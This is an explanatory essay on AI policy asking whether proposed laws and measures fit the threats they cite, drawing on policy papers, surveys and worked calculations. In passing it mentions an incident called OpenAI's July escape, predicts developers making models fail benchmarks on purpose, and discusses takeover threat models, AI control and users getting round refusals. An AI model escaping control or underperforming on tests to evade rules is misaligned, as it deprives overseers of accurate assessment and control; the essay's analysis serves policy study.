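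The 2023 statement on extinction named a threat but proposed almost no remedy, which is partly why so many rivals could sign it. Scholars likewise agreed on the threat but differed on the remedy in three papers from the Hoover Institution. By Koonin's account, all three found the challenge grave and urgent. Niall Ferguson concluded that the United States and China need arms control for AI, while Philip Zelikow, Eric Schmidt and their colleagues wanted a coalition to build defences. Koonin doubts that anyone could verify a treaty, because a training run can look like weather forecasting from outside. He prefers transparency and greater resilience.

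Often the people who describe a threat are not the people who draft the remedy. Rinehart found that advocates from Silicon Valley talked about risk and alignment, while people in Washington talked about legislation and lawsuits. In all his meetings, only one person knew of the First Amendment problems he saw in AI regulation, and that person had read about them in Rinehart's own work. When researchers write the warning and lawyers write the bill, the bill can easily omit part of the threat model.

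An advocate may also warn of a danger to get people's attention, then deliberately propose a bill that does less than the danger seems to require, because the bill needs votes. This cannot be the full explanation, because some people refuse to scale the remedy down. Scher and colleagues, for instance, propose restrictions as severe as their diagnosis.

### What drafts and lobbying records can show

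Several of these explanations can be true of the same law, and its final text rarely shows which mattered most. Earlier drafts, lobbying letters and the author's previous proposals are better evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions wait for problems | The same people proposed the remedy earlier, against another threat | Earlier bills and campaign papers |
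| Officials use existing powers | They considered a better order and rejected it for lack of authority | Commerce's drafts and legal advice on the June order, which it has not published |
| Events steer attention | Proposals change soon after an event and concern the same danger | The March framework and June order; Amodei's two essays |
| Allies have different reasons | Supporters explain the measure differently when asked separately | Interviews, surveys and signatories' own statements |
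| Interests shape the rules | The text moves toward a company's position after it lobbies | Letters on SB 1047; leaked drafts |
| Measurable dangers win | Drafters drop a danger because nobody can test for it | Successive company frameworks |
| Warnings and bills do different jobs | The same speaker offers a fuller remedy to another audience | Speeches and essays beside bills |

California's SB 1047 is one of the better-documented cases. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to legislators that it would support the bill if they made several changes, including greatly reducing the state's power to act before any harm had happened. In August the legislature narrowed that power, which shifted the remedy toward acting after harm, in the direction Anthropic had asked for. The texts don't show why Anthropic asked. It argued that safety practices were too immature for officials to enforce in advance, but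 a company that only wanted to avoid lawsuits would have written the same letter.

In federal lobbying reports, a company must list the bills it lobbied on and what it spent, but not which side it took or which clause it wanted removed. Researchers therefore depend on leaks, such as Politico's copy of Anthropic's bill, or on press accounts, such as those of the shortened testing period. Four House members asked Lutnick for his evidence and criteria for the June 12 order. His answers, together with the department's drafts, could show whether its lawyers had ruled out an order that covered Americans. If nobody there had considered one, a lack of legal power would be a much weaker excuse for leaving Americans out.

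### Mistaken charges of mismatch

Sometimes a remedy only seems mismatched because the critic is thinking of a different threat from the one the speaker had in mind. Altman and Amodei, for example, did not sign the DNA letter to stop a misaligned superintelligence.

A speaker and a critic may also agree on the steps but disagree about how people will behave at one of them. Suppose both put the chance of a catastrophe from a dangerous model at 10 percent without a disclosure law. The speaker, who supports the law, thinks bad publicity would make the company hold the model back 60 percent of the time, which lowers the risk to 4 percent. The critic thinks it would work 5 percent of the time, which lowers the risk only to 9.5 percent. The critic may call this a mismatch, but they disagree about how companies respond to bad publicity. The speaker would see no reason to redraft the law to suit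 the critic, but evidence on past disclosures could narrow the disagreement.

This defence is easy to abuse because the backers of almost any remedy can later name a threat that it fits. It is more believable if they named the threat at the time and designed the measure to address it. Lutnick named foreign military intelligence as a threat in his June letter, but Fable 5 returned without new checks on its users.

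## What goes wrong when the remedy does not fit?

A mismatched remedy leaves the threat in place and can do damage of its own. Policy analysts had named the underlying mistake long before anyone proposed AI laws.

Statistics students learn about errors of the first kind, which are false alarms, and errors of the second kind, which are missed dangers. In lectures published in 1968, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa warned of an *error of the third kind*, which is solving the wrong problem. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, defined it as the probability of having solved the wrong problem instead of the right one.

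Suppose an official has to decide whether a chatbot helps people make bioweapons. She could raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. She could also judge the chatbot correctly and still solve the wrong problem, if the attackers' real opening is a supplier that ships DNA without screening. Better tests of the chatbot would reduce the first two errors but wouldn't make the supplier screen its orders.

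It is hard to notice that you are solving the wrong problem. Mitroff and Silvers (2009) argue in *Dirty Rotten Strategies* that there are warning signs, but that nobody can be sure of having avoided this error. They also argue that interest groups sometimes lure people into it. *Dialectical Decision Theory* recommends a debate between opposing views to reduce the error.

### Four tools and their weak points

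Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of mistake in American AI policy in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They had made the argument a year earlier in a Stanford HAI policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023). The eleven researchers, most of them at Stanford, took four common proposals and asked whether the technology exists to comply with each one, whether the government has the staff and powers to run it, and which other goals it would damage. They did not consider whether Congress would pass any of them. They ran no experiment, and much of their evidence comes from older rules on food, drugs, securities and hiring.

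Guha and colleagues think that regulation, like an AI model, can be misaligned. One form is regulatory mismatch, in which a rule is not aimed at the harm that prompted it, or does not reduce it. The other is value conflict, in which a rule serves one goal at the expense of another. For example, limits on collecting personal data can keep an agency from checking whether its programmes treat racial groups equally. When 25 federal agencies tried to check this, 21 reported data problems. Guha and colleagues' idea of mismatch is broader than failing the full-obedience test, because it also includes rules that nobody can carry out.

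| Tool | What it requires | Main finding | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell the public about a system | Easy to enact, but useful only if readers can understand it, act on it and verify it | California's SB 53 requires it, with no systematic check on accuracy |
| Registration | Tell the government about a system | Size and computing power may not track risk | By Anthropic's count, most Claude models of 2026 took under 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
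| Licensing | Get permission before building or selling | Hard to set a standard for a model with no single use, and likely to favour big firms | The June order worked like a licence, with no published criteria |
| Auditing | Have someone verify a system | Works if auditors are independent and share standards, which AI auditors did not | Illinois requires audits but lets developers choose and pay the auditor |

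Legislators have since taken up one of the study's main recommendations, incident reporting. But state laws define an incident so narrowly that OpenAI's July escape may not have counted. The study also recommended a body to oversee private auditors, like the board that has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. The FRONTIER Act would do something similar by licensing AI auditors, but Congress has not passed it.

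The study's scepticism about bioweapons has held up less well. In an MIT class, students without scientific training had got chatbots to name four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Guha and colleagues compared the chatbots' answers with passages from Wikipedia and found similar pointers. Two experiments in 2024 also found no significant difference between the attack plans of people who had a chatbot and people who had only the internet. But *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) cites later evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI that newer models do give useful help. The advice on policing laboratories and DNA suppliers has held up better, because it never depended on how good the chatbots were.

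### What disclosure has done elsewhere

A remedy that does not protect people may still lead them to relax, or to stop asking for one that would. This false assurance is the best documented of the errors, though most of the evidence comes from outside AI. In several studies that Guha and colleagues cite, advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest to their clients then gave more biased advice. The clients felt more uncomfortable about rejecting it, and the disclosure led them to make worse decisions.

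American regulators gave up random sampling of food products, and in 1994 Congress's auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry. Penalties do not solve this problem if officials do not enforce them. More than half of a sample of clinical trials broke federal rules on reporting results because officials avoided imposing fines, which could reach thousands of dollars a day. Consumers also ignore warnings they see too often, such as California's notices about carcinogens and European websites' notices about cookies.

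There are early AI cases too. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit, but it had apparently restricted the audit's scope, and readers had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the report. US Customs and Border Protection at first left its facial scanning of travellers, one of the government's most heavily used systems, off a public list of federal AI systems.

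Disclosure has worked in finance. After hedge funds had to register and disclose, they changed their internal governance and misreported less. This happened even without much enforcement, because their investors were sophisticated enough to use the information. But a study of international accounting rules found benefits mainly in places that tightened enforcement at the same time.

Frontier AI laws are less able to protect people through disclosure alone. A family choosing between two minivans can use a fuel-efficiency figure, but someone at risk from an engineered virus cannot protect herself by choosing a different chatbot. A regulator or a very large customer has to act on the disclosure for her. It is not yet known whether SB 53 has made anyone complacent.

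### Firms that redesign and people who pay

Companies also redesign products to avoid triggering a rule. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China. Within weeks Nvidia was offering the A800, which fell below the limit because it moved data between chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. It calculated as fast as the chip it replaced, so buyers gave up little. The government tightened the rule a year later. Guha and colleagues point out that a redesign is not always evasion, because a less dangerous product fulfils part of a rule's purpose.

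AI developers could similarly make a model fail a benchmark on purpose, or respond to a cap on perplexity by moving work into reinforcement learning. These are still predictions. The Claude models below California's threshold seem to be there because Anthropic trained them efficiently, and there is no public evidence that it kept them small to avoid the law.

Rules can also burden people who pose no risk, as the June order did when it shut out foreign researchers who could have helped repair Fable 5. Among such rules, licensing has the longest record. By one historical account, early American licences in medicine, plumbing and cosmetology sharply reduced the number of Black practitioners, because unions and professional schools had racist admission policies. But some studies found that licensing improved the quality of service in health-care trades that had been open to anyone. Such a burden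 may be worth accepting if the licence reduces a real danger, but a mismatched licence imposes the burden without protecting people from the threat.

Guha and colleagues also worried about small firms that cannot afford lawyers and compliance staff. SB 53 addresses much of that concern by exempting them from its heavier duties. A broad licensing requirement for training models would raise it again, especially for university researchers and volunteers who publish models for others to study.

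### Costs that are mostly predicted

A government that assigns its few AI experts to the wrong task has fewer left for the right one. Fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs went into public service in 2022. About thirty Stanford students needed over a year to list the federal government's uses of AI. The website Hugging Face hosted more than 120,000 models when Guha and colleagues wrote. If 1 percent of them had to register and each registration took an expert a week to check, the checks would occupy 25 experts for a year.

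Spending time on harmless models won't necessarily cause examiners to miss a dangerous one, and nobody has documented such a case. Routine work can also train staff for harder work later, which is why Bullock would have a new agency start by reading safety frameworks.

A poorly matched remedy may also damage credibility. In 2010 the biologist Craig Venter announced a cell with a synthetic genome. Congress held a hearing, and commentators warned that amateurs would make pathogens at home. One article imagined a virus aimed at the president's DNA. A study by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, later found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. Guha and colleagues see an "uncanny resemblance" between this episode and the debate about AI.

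The comparison shows that a technology can cause more alarm than harm, at least for a time, but a few years without a disaster are weak evidence about the risk of a rare one. A catastrophe with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has about a 90 percent chance (0.99<sup>10</sup>) of not happening in ten years. The public may still lose patience with the warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where forecasters had issued more false alarms. There is no comparable study of AI warnings. A mismatched remedy would make it harder to keep the public's trust, because its backers could not honestly claim that it had prevented a disaster in those years.

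### When alignment helps the wrong person

A remedy for one threat can make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this may be true of AI alignment, the effort to make systems pursue the goals people intend. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), future AI that is better than people at almost all intellectual work. Alignment is meant to prevent an AGI from having the wrong goals, which might lead it to take power from humanity because power is useful for almost any goal. But an AGI with the goals its operators chose would help those operators, and some of them might want to rule everyone else.

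The argument is that alignment techniques help malicious operators as much as honest ones, because they make systems more predictable and useful. Someone planning a coup or an attack needs a system that will reliably carry out a long series of steps as instructed. A misaligned system would serve them poorly because they cannot predict what it will do.

The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that this follows from the definition of alignment, since an aligned system does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that it depends on the *alignment target*, the group whose goals the system is meant to serve. A system aligned to one company may ignore everyone else's interests, but a target that includes everyone whose interests matter morally leaves nobody out.

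Alignment also varies in how long it lasts. A *statically* aligned system shares its operators' current goals but may not adopt new ones, which makes a long conspiracy harder to run but can leave the system misaligned. A *dynamically* aligned system adopts every new goal its operators take up, including worse ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore describe a trade-off that varies with the alignment technique, and they examine several techniques in current use.

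| Technique | How it works | How it could aid misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People compare answers, a second model learns their preferences, and training rewards the main model for satisfying them | The model becomes more useful to anyone who gets past its refusals, and new ratings can teach it worse goals |
| Direct preference optimization | Trains the model on people's comparisons directly, with no second model | Retraining for a bad purpose becomes simpler and cheaper |
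| Constitutional AI | A language model supplies the feedback instead of people | A malicious developer needs fewer human helpers |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find internal activity linked to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen it | The same method can make the model dishonest or more inclined to seek power |

Developers use the feedback techniques to make models helpful, harmless and honest. Harmlessness training is meant to keep criminals from benefiting from a model's helpfulness and honesty, but users keep finding ways around it, and a small amount of further training can remove it. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model that is too erratic to carry out most plans, and 2 succeed. Training then makes the model helpful enough for 200 of them to succeed, but its refusals stop 95 percent of those 200. Even so, 10 people now succeed instead of 2. If the refusals stopped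 99.5 percent, only one person would succeed, and the training would have reduced misuse.

What someone can do to a model also depends on their access to it. Anyone with a chat window can try to get past its refusals, but retraining it requires more access, and representation engineering requires access to its internal activity. A developer's staff have all of this access, as does a government that coerces them or a thief who steals the weights. Anthropic's 2022 paper on constitutional AI acknowledged the danger, saying the method would make it easier to train "pernicious systems".

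Some safety goals may make the problem worse. A *corrigible* system lets people correct its goals, so whoever gains control of it can give it new ones. A system that only accepts being switched off, as Microsoft's draft code requires, would be less useful to a usurper, who could stop it but not necessarily redirect it.

All of this is a prediction about systems that do not yet exist, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative". They did not measure how much misuse occurs with and without a given technique. They note that when someone tricks a model, alignment has failed to prevent misuse but has not necessarily caused it. A malicious developer might build an obedient system without help from safety researchers, since companies want obedient products anyway. Even if alignment increases misuse, it may prevent more harm than it adds, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and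 Dung do not recommend giving it up.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend work that might escape the trade-off. Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when it receives strange or hostile inputs, which would defeat many attempts to trick it without giving anyone finer control over the model's goals. But a perfectly robust model with bad goals would be hard to correct. Another candidate is AI control, which looks for safeguards that work even if a model is trying to subvert them. These safeguards could also help against human attackers if developers tracked who was using which system and how. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would like a research programme, "worst-case AI safety", devoted to preventing a takeover without making models easier to steer in detail.

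They are more hopeful about changes in the rules and incentives around AI. If developers raced less, everyone would have more time for precautions against both misuse and misalignment. External risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm and identity checks on customers could each reduce one without increasing the other. Identity checks, for instance, do little about a misaligned model, but they don't make misalignment more likely.

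Publishing a model's weights lets poorly funded researchers study the model and find faults, but it also lets criminals remove the safeguards. Keeping the weights secret avoids that problem but leaves control of the model with fewer people.

### One laboratory instead of many

A government worried about misuse might go further and merge the leading laboratories into one guarded project. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 2 percent chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18 percent. A single project with the same security would lower the chance to 2 percent. With no domestic rival, it could also take more time over safety.

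But the merger would remove a safeguard against the people in charge. A president or chief executive who controls one of ten comparable laboratories faces nine others that could expose or resist him. If there is only one laboratory, he has no such rivals at home. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that any human can be trusted with a monopoly on aligned AGI. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who later worked on *AI-Enabled Coups*, tentatively concluded in a 2024 essay that merging Western projects would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power.

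Successful alignment makes this danger worse, because a monopoly is more useful to a ruler if the system reliably obeys him. The merged project might therefore be both safest against theft and most dangerous in its leaders' hands once its researchers have solved alignment.

No government has merged its leading AI laboratories, so the benefits and dangers of doing so are still predictions. Power could also become concentrated without an official merger. Guha and colleagues expect strict licensing requirements to favour established companies that can afford to meet them, as costly approval procedures have done in the drug industry. A legislator who wants licences to keep dangerous models away from terrorists therefore also has to consider how many companies can afford one.

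## When is it reasonable to propose a remedy that falls short of the threat?

An advocate may believe that only a halt to AI development would prevent extinction, and that no legislature will pass one. She must then choose between asking for the halt anyway and backing a milder measure that might become law. People who fear extinction have argued about this choice for years, sometimes bitterly.

### The case for asking openly

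*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023) makes the harshest accusation, which is that people in AI safety are lying about the remedy they think is needed. It was written by Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur, and Gabriel "Gabe" Alfour, who later devised the strategy of ControlAI, the group that drafted Britain's bill against superintelligence. They had met many people in the field who privately thought that all progress toward human-level AI should stop, but who publicly supported company safety frameworks because these seemed feasible. They count it as lying to hide a belief in a way that predictably misleads others, even if every sentence is true.

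That stretches the word, as several readers objected, but the practical argument doesn't depend on that usage. If people who want a halt praise a milder measure in public, politicians will reasonably conclude that experts think the milder measure is enough. Each person who stays quiet about wanting a halt also makes it harder for the next to speak. Leahy and Gabe say that politicians and others kept telling them they were a minority, and that Amodei had used the frameworks to make a moratorium look like the extreme end of an extreme position.

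At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman that he had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then turned to its effect on jobs. Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". A senator who relied on that answer would have had little reason to look for a remedy against extinction.

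Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a friendlier version of the argument in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He describes a dinner where he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a worry about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

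Soares thinks a mild request can make a grave warning look suspicious, because listeners would expect people who believed everyone was going to die to ask for more than annual reports. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047 to write a bill explicitly about extinction. They didn't, and he noticed that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance kept describing AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry. A friend who helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker version might have become law. Soares admits that the episode fits both views. He undersells the bill, though, by describing it as more or less a duty to file annual safety reports. The version Newsom vetoed would have barred the release of unreasonably dangerous models.

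When a commenter asked who would have switched to supporting SB 1047 if it had been stronger, Soares had no confident answer. He recalled thinking at the time that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but better for the public debate, but said this might be hindsight.

His better evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, including some who praised the book in private, and an endorsement commits a person to much less than a vote does.

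### What ControlAI's signatures show

ControlAI has tested the blunt approach on a larger scale. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) argues that most lawmakers have never heard about extinction risk, and that persuading them is the easiest part once somebody explains it. Experts had warned him that such talk was outside the "Overton window", the range of ideas politicians can take seriously. By February, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and 112 had signed its statement.

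The most detailed assessment is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author. They disclose a conflict of interest, since both belong to a community that works with ControlAI. They count 125 signatories by May 5, 2026, after sixteen months of work by about three staff who started with no contacts in Parliament. That is about 94 signatures a year, compared with about 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign that they consider the closest comparison. Roughly half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

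The comparison is less flattering to ControlAI if one counts only MPs. Of the 125 politicians who signed, 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, and about half of the rest are in the House of Lords. ControlAI therefore persuaded about 46 MPs in sixteen months, while the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on Europe, persuaded 87 in about a year. The People's Pledge had famous backers and a popular cause, so ControlAI's result is still good for a small group with an unfamiliar cause. A critic replying to Alfour looked up five of the MPs who had signed and found that only one had said anything about superintelligence.

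The content of the lawmakers' statement matters more than the number who signed it. They noted that Nobel laureates and AI executives consider preventing extinction a global priority, agreed that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and called for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but not for a halt. A lawmaker could sign this and then vote for a British version of SB 53. The campaign is therefore decent evidence that legislators will listen to frank talk about the threat, but little evidence about whether they will accept a remedy of the same size.

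ControlAI has since asked for more, and this stronger request has also won support from legislators, though it has not yet produced a law. In Canada, Conservative, Bloc Québécois and independent MPs have endorsed ControlAI's statement seeking an international regime to prohibit superintelligence. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham in September to back the bill for a ban. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

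### The case for starting small

In *tlevin's Shortform*, Trevor Levin argued in 2024 that people in AI policy think too much about moving the Overton window and too little about ratchets. He suggested that a small reform is hard to reverse and leaves advocates less to ask for next time, whereas a radical proposal can make its backers look unreasonable. He had heard people cite Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time* as proof that those worried about AI want to bomb data centers. He also pointed to the American farm lobby, which he thought had won its huge yearly subsidies by quietly making friends.

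Levin's main example from AI policy was the reporting duty in President Biden's executive order. It put an office in charge of collecting information about frontier models and gave that office legal authority that a later government could expand. The next administration instead rescinded the order in January 2025. The institute that Biden's administration set up to test models survived under a new name, CAISI, and several bills would now strengthen it. A reform seems harder to undo when it creates an organisation that officials find useful than when it depends on one president's order.

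Proposing a modest bill may help less in Congress than Levin assumes. Someone with long experience in Washington replied to him that Congress now passes few bills, and that those it does pass tend to be either very ambitious or huge packages into which members slip small proposals. Sanders's ban faces long odds, but lawmakers have struggled to agree even on less sweeping rules (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Levin's assumption holds up better in California, where Newsom vetoed Wiener's strong bill and signed the weak one a year later.

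Another reply came from an advocate who had asked 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings. They disliked people who were badly informed or rude, or who had no specific request, but none complained about radical ideas. Holly Elmore, who organises protests for a pause, warns about forecasts of what is feasible in *Overton window shift amnesia*. She writes that experts told her about three years ago that a pause was all but impossible, and that the idea has since moved quickly toward the mainstream. A commenter on Soares's post attributes that kind of shift almost entirely to better AI. If that is right, neither strategy contributed much to it.

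Many moderates also propose the remedies they sincerely want. A commenter on Soares's post, who argued from the view that the chance of disaster is about 25 percent, could not honestly tell officials that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop", because a badly designed stop might make things worse. The commenter compared this to the position of Iranian leftists, who were right that the Shah's rule should end but did not control what replaced it. Someone with that view can be sincere in asking only for audits and incident reports.

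Even a person who wants a halt can support a weaker measure without deceiving anyone. A reader of Leahy and Gabe's essay compared such a person to a campaigner who wants a $20 minimum wage but lobbies for $15 because it can pass. The campaigner is dishonest only if she denies wanting $20. Soares accepts something close to this, since he would tell a sceptical senator plainly what he believes and then work with the senator wherever their interests overlap. On that reading, the two sides can back the same bill, though they still disagree about whether its supporters should say publicly that it is not enough.

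### Can one measure serve several threats?

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen argued in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952) that a government with several independent targets needs at least as many independent instruments. This principle, known as *Tinbergen's rule*, gives a reason to doubt the claim, often made by supporters of a broad measure, that it helps with many dangers at once.

Suppose each unit of a policy instrument moves one target by 2 and another by 1, and the government wants to move both by exactly 4. Two units move them by 4 and 2, and four units move them by 8 and 4, so no amount moves both by 4. A second instrument solves the problem unless it also moves the targets in a ratio of 2 to 1, because then it has the same effect as using more of the first.

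Risk-reduction targets are easier to meet, because it is fine for a risk to fall further than planned. Four units would be enough, since both risks would fall by at least 4. One measure can therefore address several threats if it lowers all of them and people will accept its burdens. This works best when different chains of events include the same step. DNA screening and protecting model weights are examples, since each can hinder both a misaligned model and a criminal.

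The rule applies again when a measure has no effect on one of the threats, because expanding the measure won't help. More DNA screening, for example, won't calm a nuclear crisis. The rule also applies when a measure lowers one threat and raises another, as a merger of the leading laboratories might. Expanding that measure makes the second threat worse, so the government needs a different measure to address it.

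Tinbergen assumed that the government knows what its instruments do. William Brainard showed in *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967) that a government unsure of their effects should generally use more instruments than it has targets, because the instruments' errors may partly cancel out. This supports layered defences, provided that the layers fail for different reasons. Published frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers all depend on somebody acting on the information, so all three fail together if officials ignore it.

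### What experts thought in 2024

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), by Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, is the best survey on which measures help against several risks, though it is two years old. The researchers invited 303 experts, and the 76 who took part rated 27 measures that a developer of large models could take. They rated each measure against four risks taken from the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction and other threats to public health, and harmful discrimination. The researchers told them to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw them. This is close to the assumption behind the full-obedience test.

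For each measure, Uuk and colleagues calculated the share of experts who agreed that it would effectively reduce each risk. The table gives the lowest and highest shares across the four risks for the eight measures they recommend most.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70% | 86% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66% | 75% |
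| Outside review of how a company tests | 63% | 83% |
| Outside audit before release | 62% | 87% |
| Risk committees and similar company structures | 59% | 79% |
| Red lines set by a third party, with a halt if a model crosses them | 51% | 78% |
| Filtering of requests and answers | 51% | 84% |

Whistleblower protection varies by only 9 points and filtering by 33. This is roughly what one would expect, since whistleblower protection is a general measure that lets employees report any kind of danger, while a filter has to detect specific dangerous text. Almost two-thirds of the experts included outside audits when each picked a set of ten measures. Some wrote that audits alone might not be enough for complex or long-term risks.

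These figures give broad measures some support, but they show how many experts thought a measure would reduce a risk, not how large a reduction they expected. A measure that 90 percent of experts expected to help slightly would score higher than one that half of them expected to solve the problem. None of the four risks was loss of control, so we cannot tell from the survey whether reports and audits are an adequate remedy for the risk of extinction.

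The survey also has limits. Only six respondents, about 8 percent, worked in industry, compared with 17 percent of those invited. Everyone rated all four risks, including ones outside their own field. Uuk and colleagues chose measures partly because experts had recommended them before, which favored familiar ideas. The larger survey of 272 experts in late 2025 covered the severity of risks. A newer survey on remedies would be useful now that several of these measures are law.

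### A comparison with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows when a broad measure beats one fitted to a particular threat. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that over ten years a bioweapon attack has a 2 percent chance, a catastrophic loss of control 8 percent and an AI-enabled coup 4 percent, and that all three would be equally bad. The chances add up to 14 percentage points.

A broad measure, perhaps a reporting law, cuts each chance by a tenth, which removes 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.4 points. A measure fitted to loss of control cuts that chance by 60 percent and leaves the others alone. It removes 4.8 points and is clearly better. But a measure that cuts the chance of a bioweapon attack by 60 percent removes only 1.2 points, so the broad measure narrowly beats it. In general, the fitted measure is better when

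threat's share of the total risk > broad cut ÷ fitted cut

which here means a share above one-sixth (10 ÷ 60). Someone who thinks that losing control would be far worse than the other two disasters should give it more weight, which increases its share and favours the measure fitted to it.

If both measures can pass, nobody has to choose between them. The choice is harder when the broad measure can pass now and the fitted one, which targets loss of control, can pass only later. If the fitted measure has a 50 percent chance of passing when the broad one has not been enacted first, the expected risk without the broad measure is 14 − 0.5 × 4.8 = 11.6 points. With the broad measure in place, the total starts at 12.6 points, and the fitted measure would remove 60 percent of the remaining 7.2 points for loss of control, or 4.32 points.

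| Broad measure enacted? | Chance that the fitted one follows | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|
| No | 50% | 11.6 points |
| Yes | 60% | 10.0 points |
| Yes | 50% | 10.4 points |
| Yes | 40% | 10.9 points |
| Yes | 23% | 11.6 points |
| Yes | 10% | 12.2 points |

The broad measure is worth having even if it makes the better one somewhat less likely. It does harm on balance only if it lowers the chance of getting the better measure below about 23 percent. If it cut only the other two risks and did nothing about loss of control, that limit would be 37.5 percent, so a much smaller political setback to the better measure would make a mismatched one harmful on balance.

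A lot depends on how likely the fitted measure was to begin with. If its chance was below 29 percent (1.4 ÷ 4.8), the broad measure is better even if it rules the fitted one out completely. Levin and Alfour disagree about something close to this. Levin imagines that a policy strong enough to work would be a "2% shot", while Alfour thinks lawmakers will act once someone has informed them. Levin grants that the long shot is better if there is no time to build on small wins. But a 2 percent chance of removing 4.8 points is worth about 0.1 point, so by these numbers the long shot is better even then only if the small win does almost nothing by itself.

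Nobody has measured whether a weak AI law makes a strong one less likely. The closest evidence comes from climate policy. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein ran six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Support for a carbon tax fell when participants could also choose a cheap measure, automatic enrolment in green electricity plans. When the researchers told participants how little automatic enrolment would achieve, support for the tax no longer fell, and support for enrolment stayed the same. If people react to AI laws in the same way, Soares and Levin could both have most of what they want, because advocates could back a weak law while admitting how little it would achieve.

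### When a short measure is defensible

The first condition is therefore that the backers say what the measure will not do. Newsom met this condition when he said that SB 53 does too little. A legislator who fears extinction but presents a reporting law as the answer to it fails the condition, and makes it harder for colleagues to see the need for a second law.

The measure should also put in place something that an adequate remedy would need anyway. A duty to report any loss of control, even a harmless one, meets this test because officials could not enforce a halt if they never heard about such incidents. Bullock's inexperienced federal agency also meets it. The quarterly reports in Sanders's data center bill do not, because they leave out what companies train.

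Finally, the partial measure must not block or replace one that would match the threat. Sometimes the risk of blocking is clear from the text, as in the draft Great American AI Act, whose three-year bar on state laws could have blocked stronger rules. Political blocking is harder to detect, and the best sign is probably whether the partial measure's backers keep working on the fuller one.

In March 2026, Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind Britain's proposed ban, and a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. This power would be used late in any loss of control, perhaps too late. But the amendment would also require the minister to report on the causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence, and a government would need the power to switch machines off to enforce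 a ban. Sobel introduced the ban six months later.
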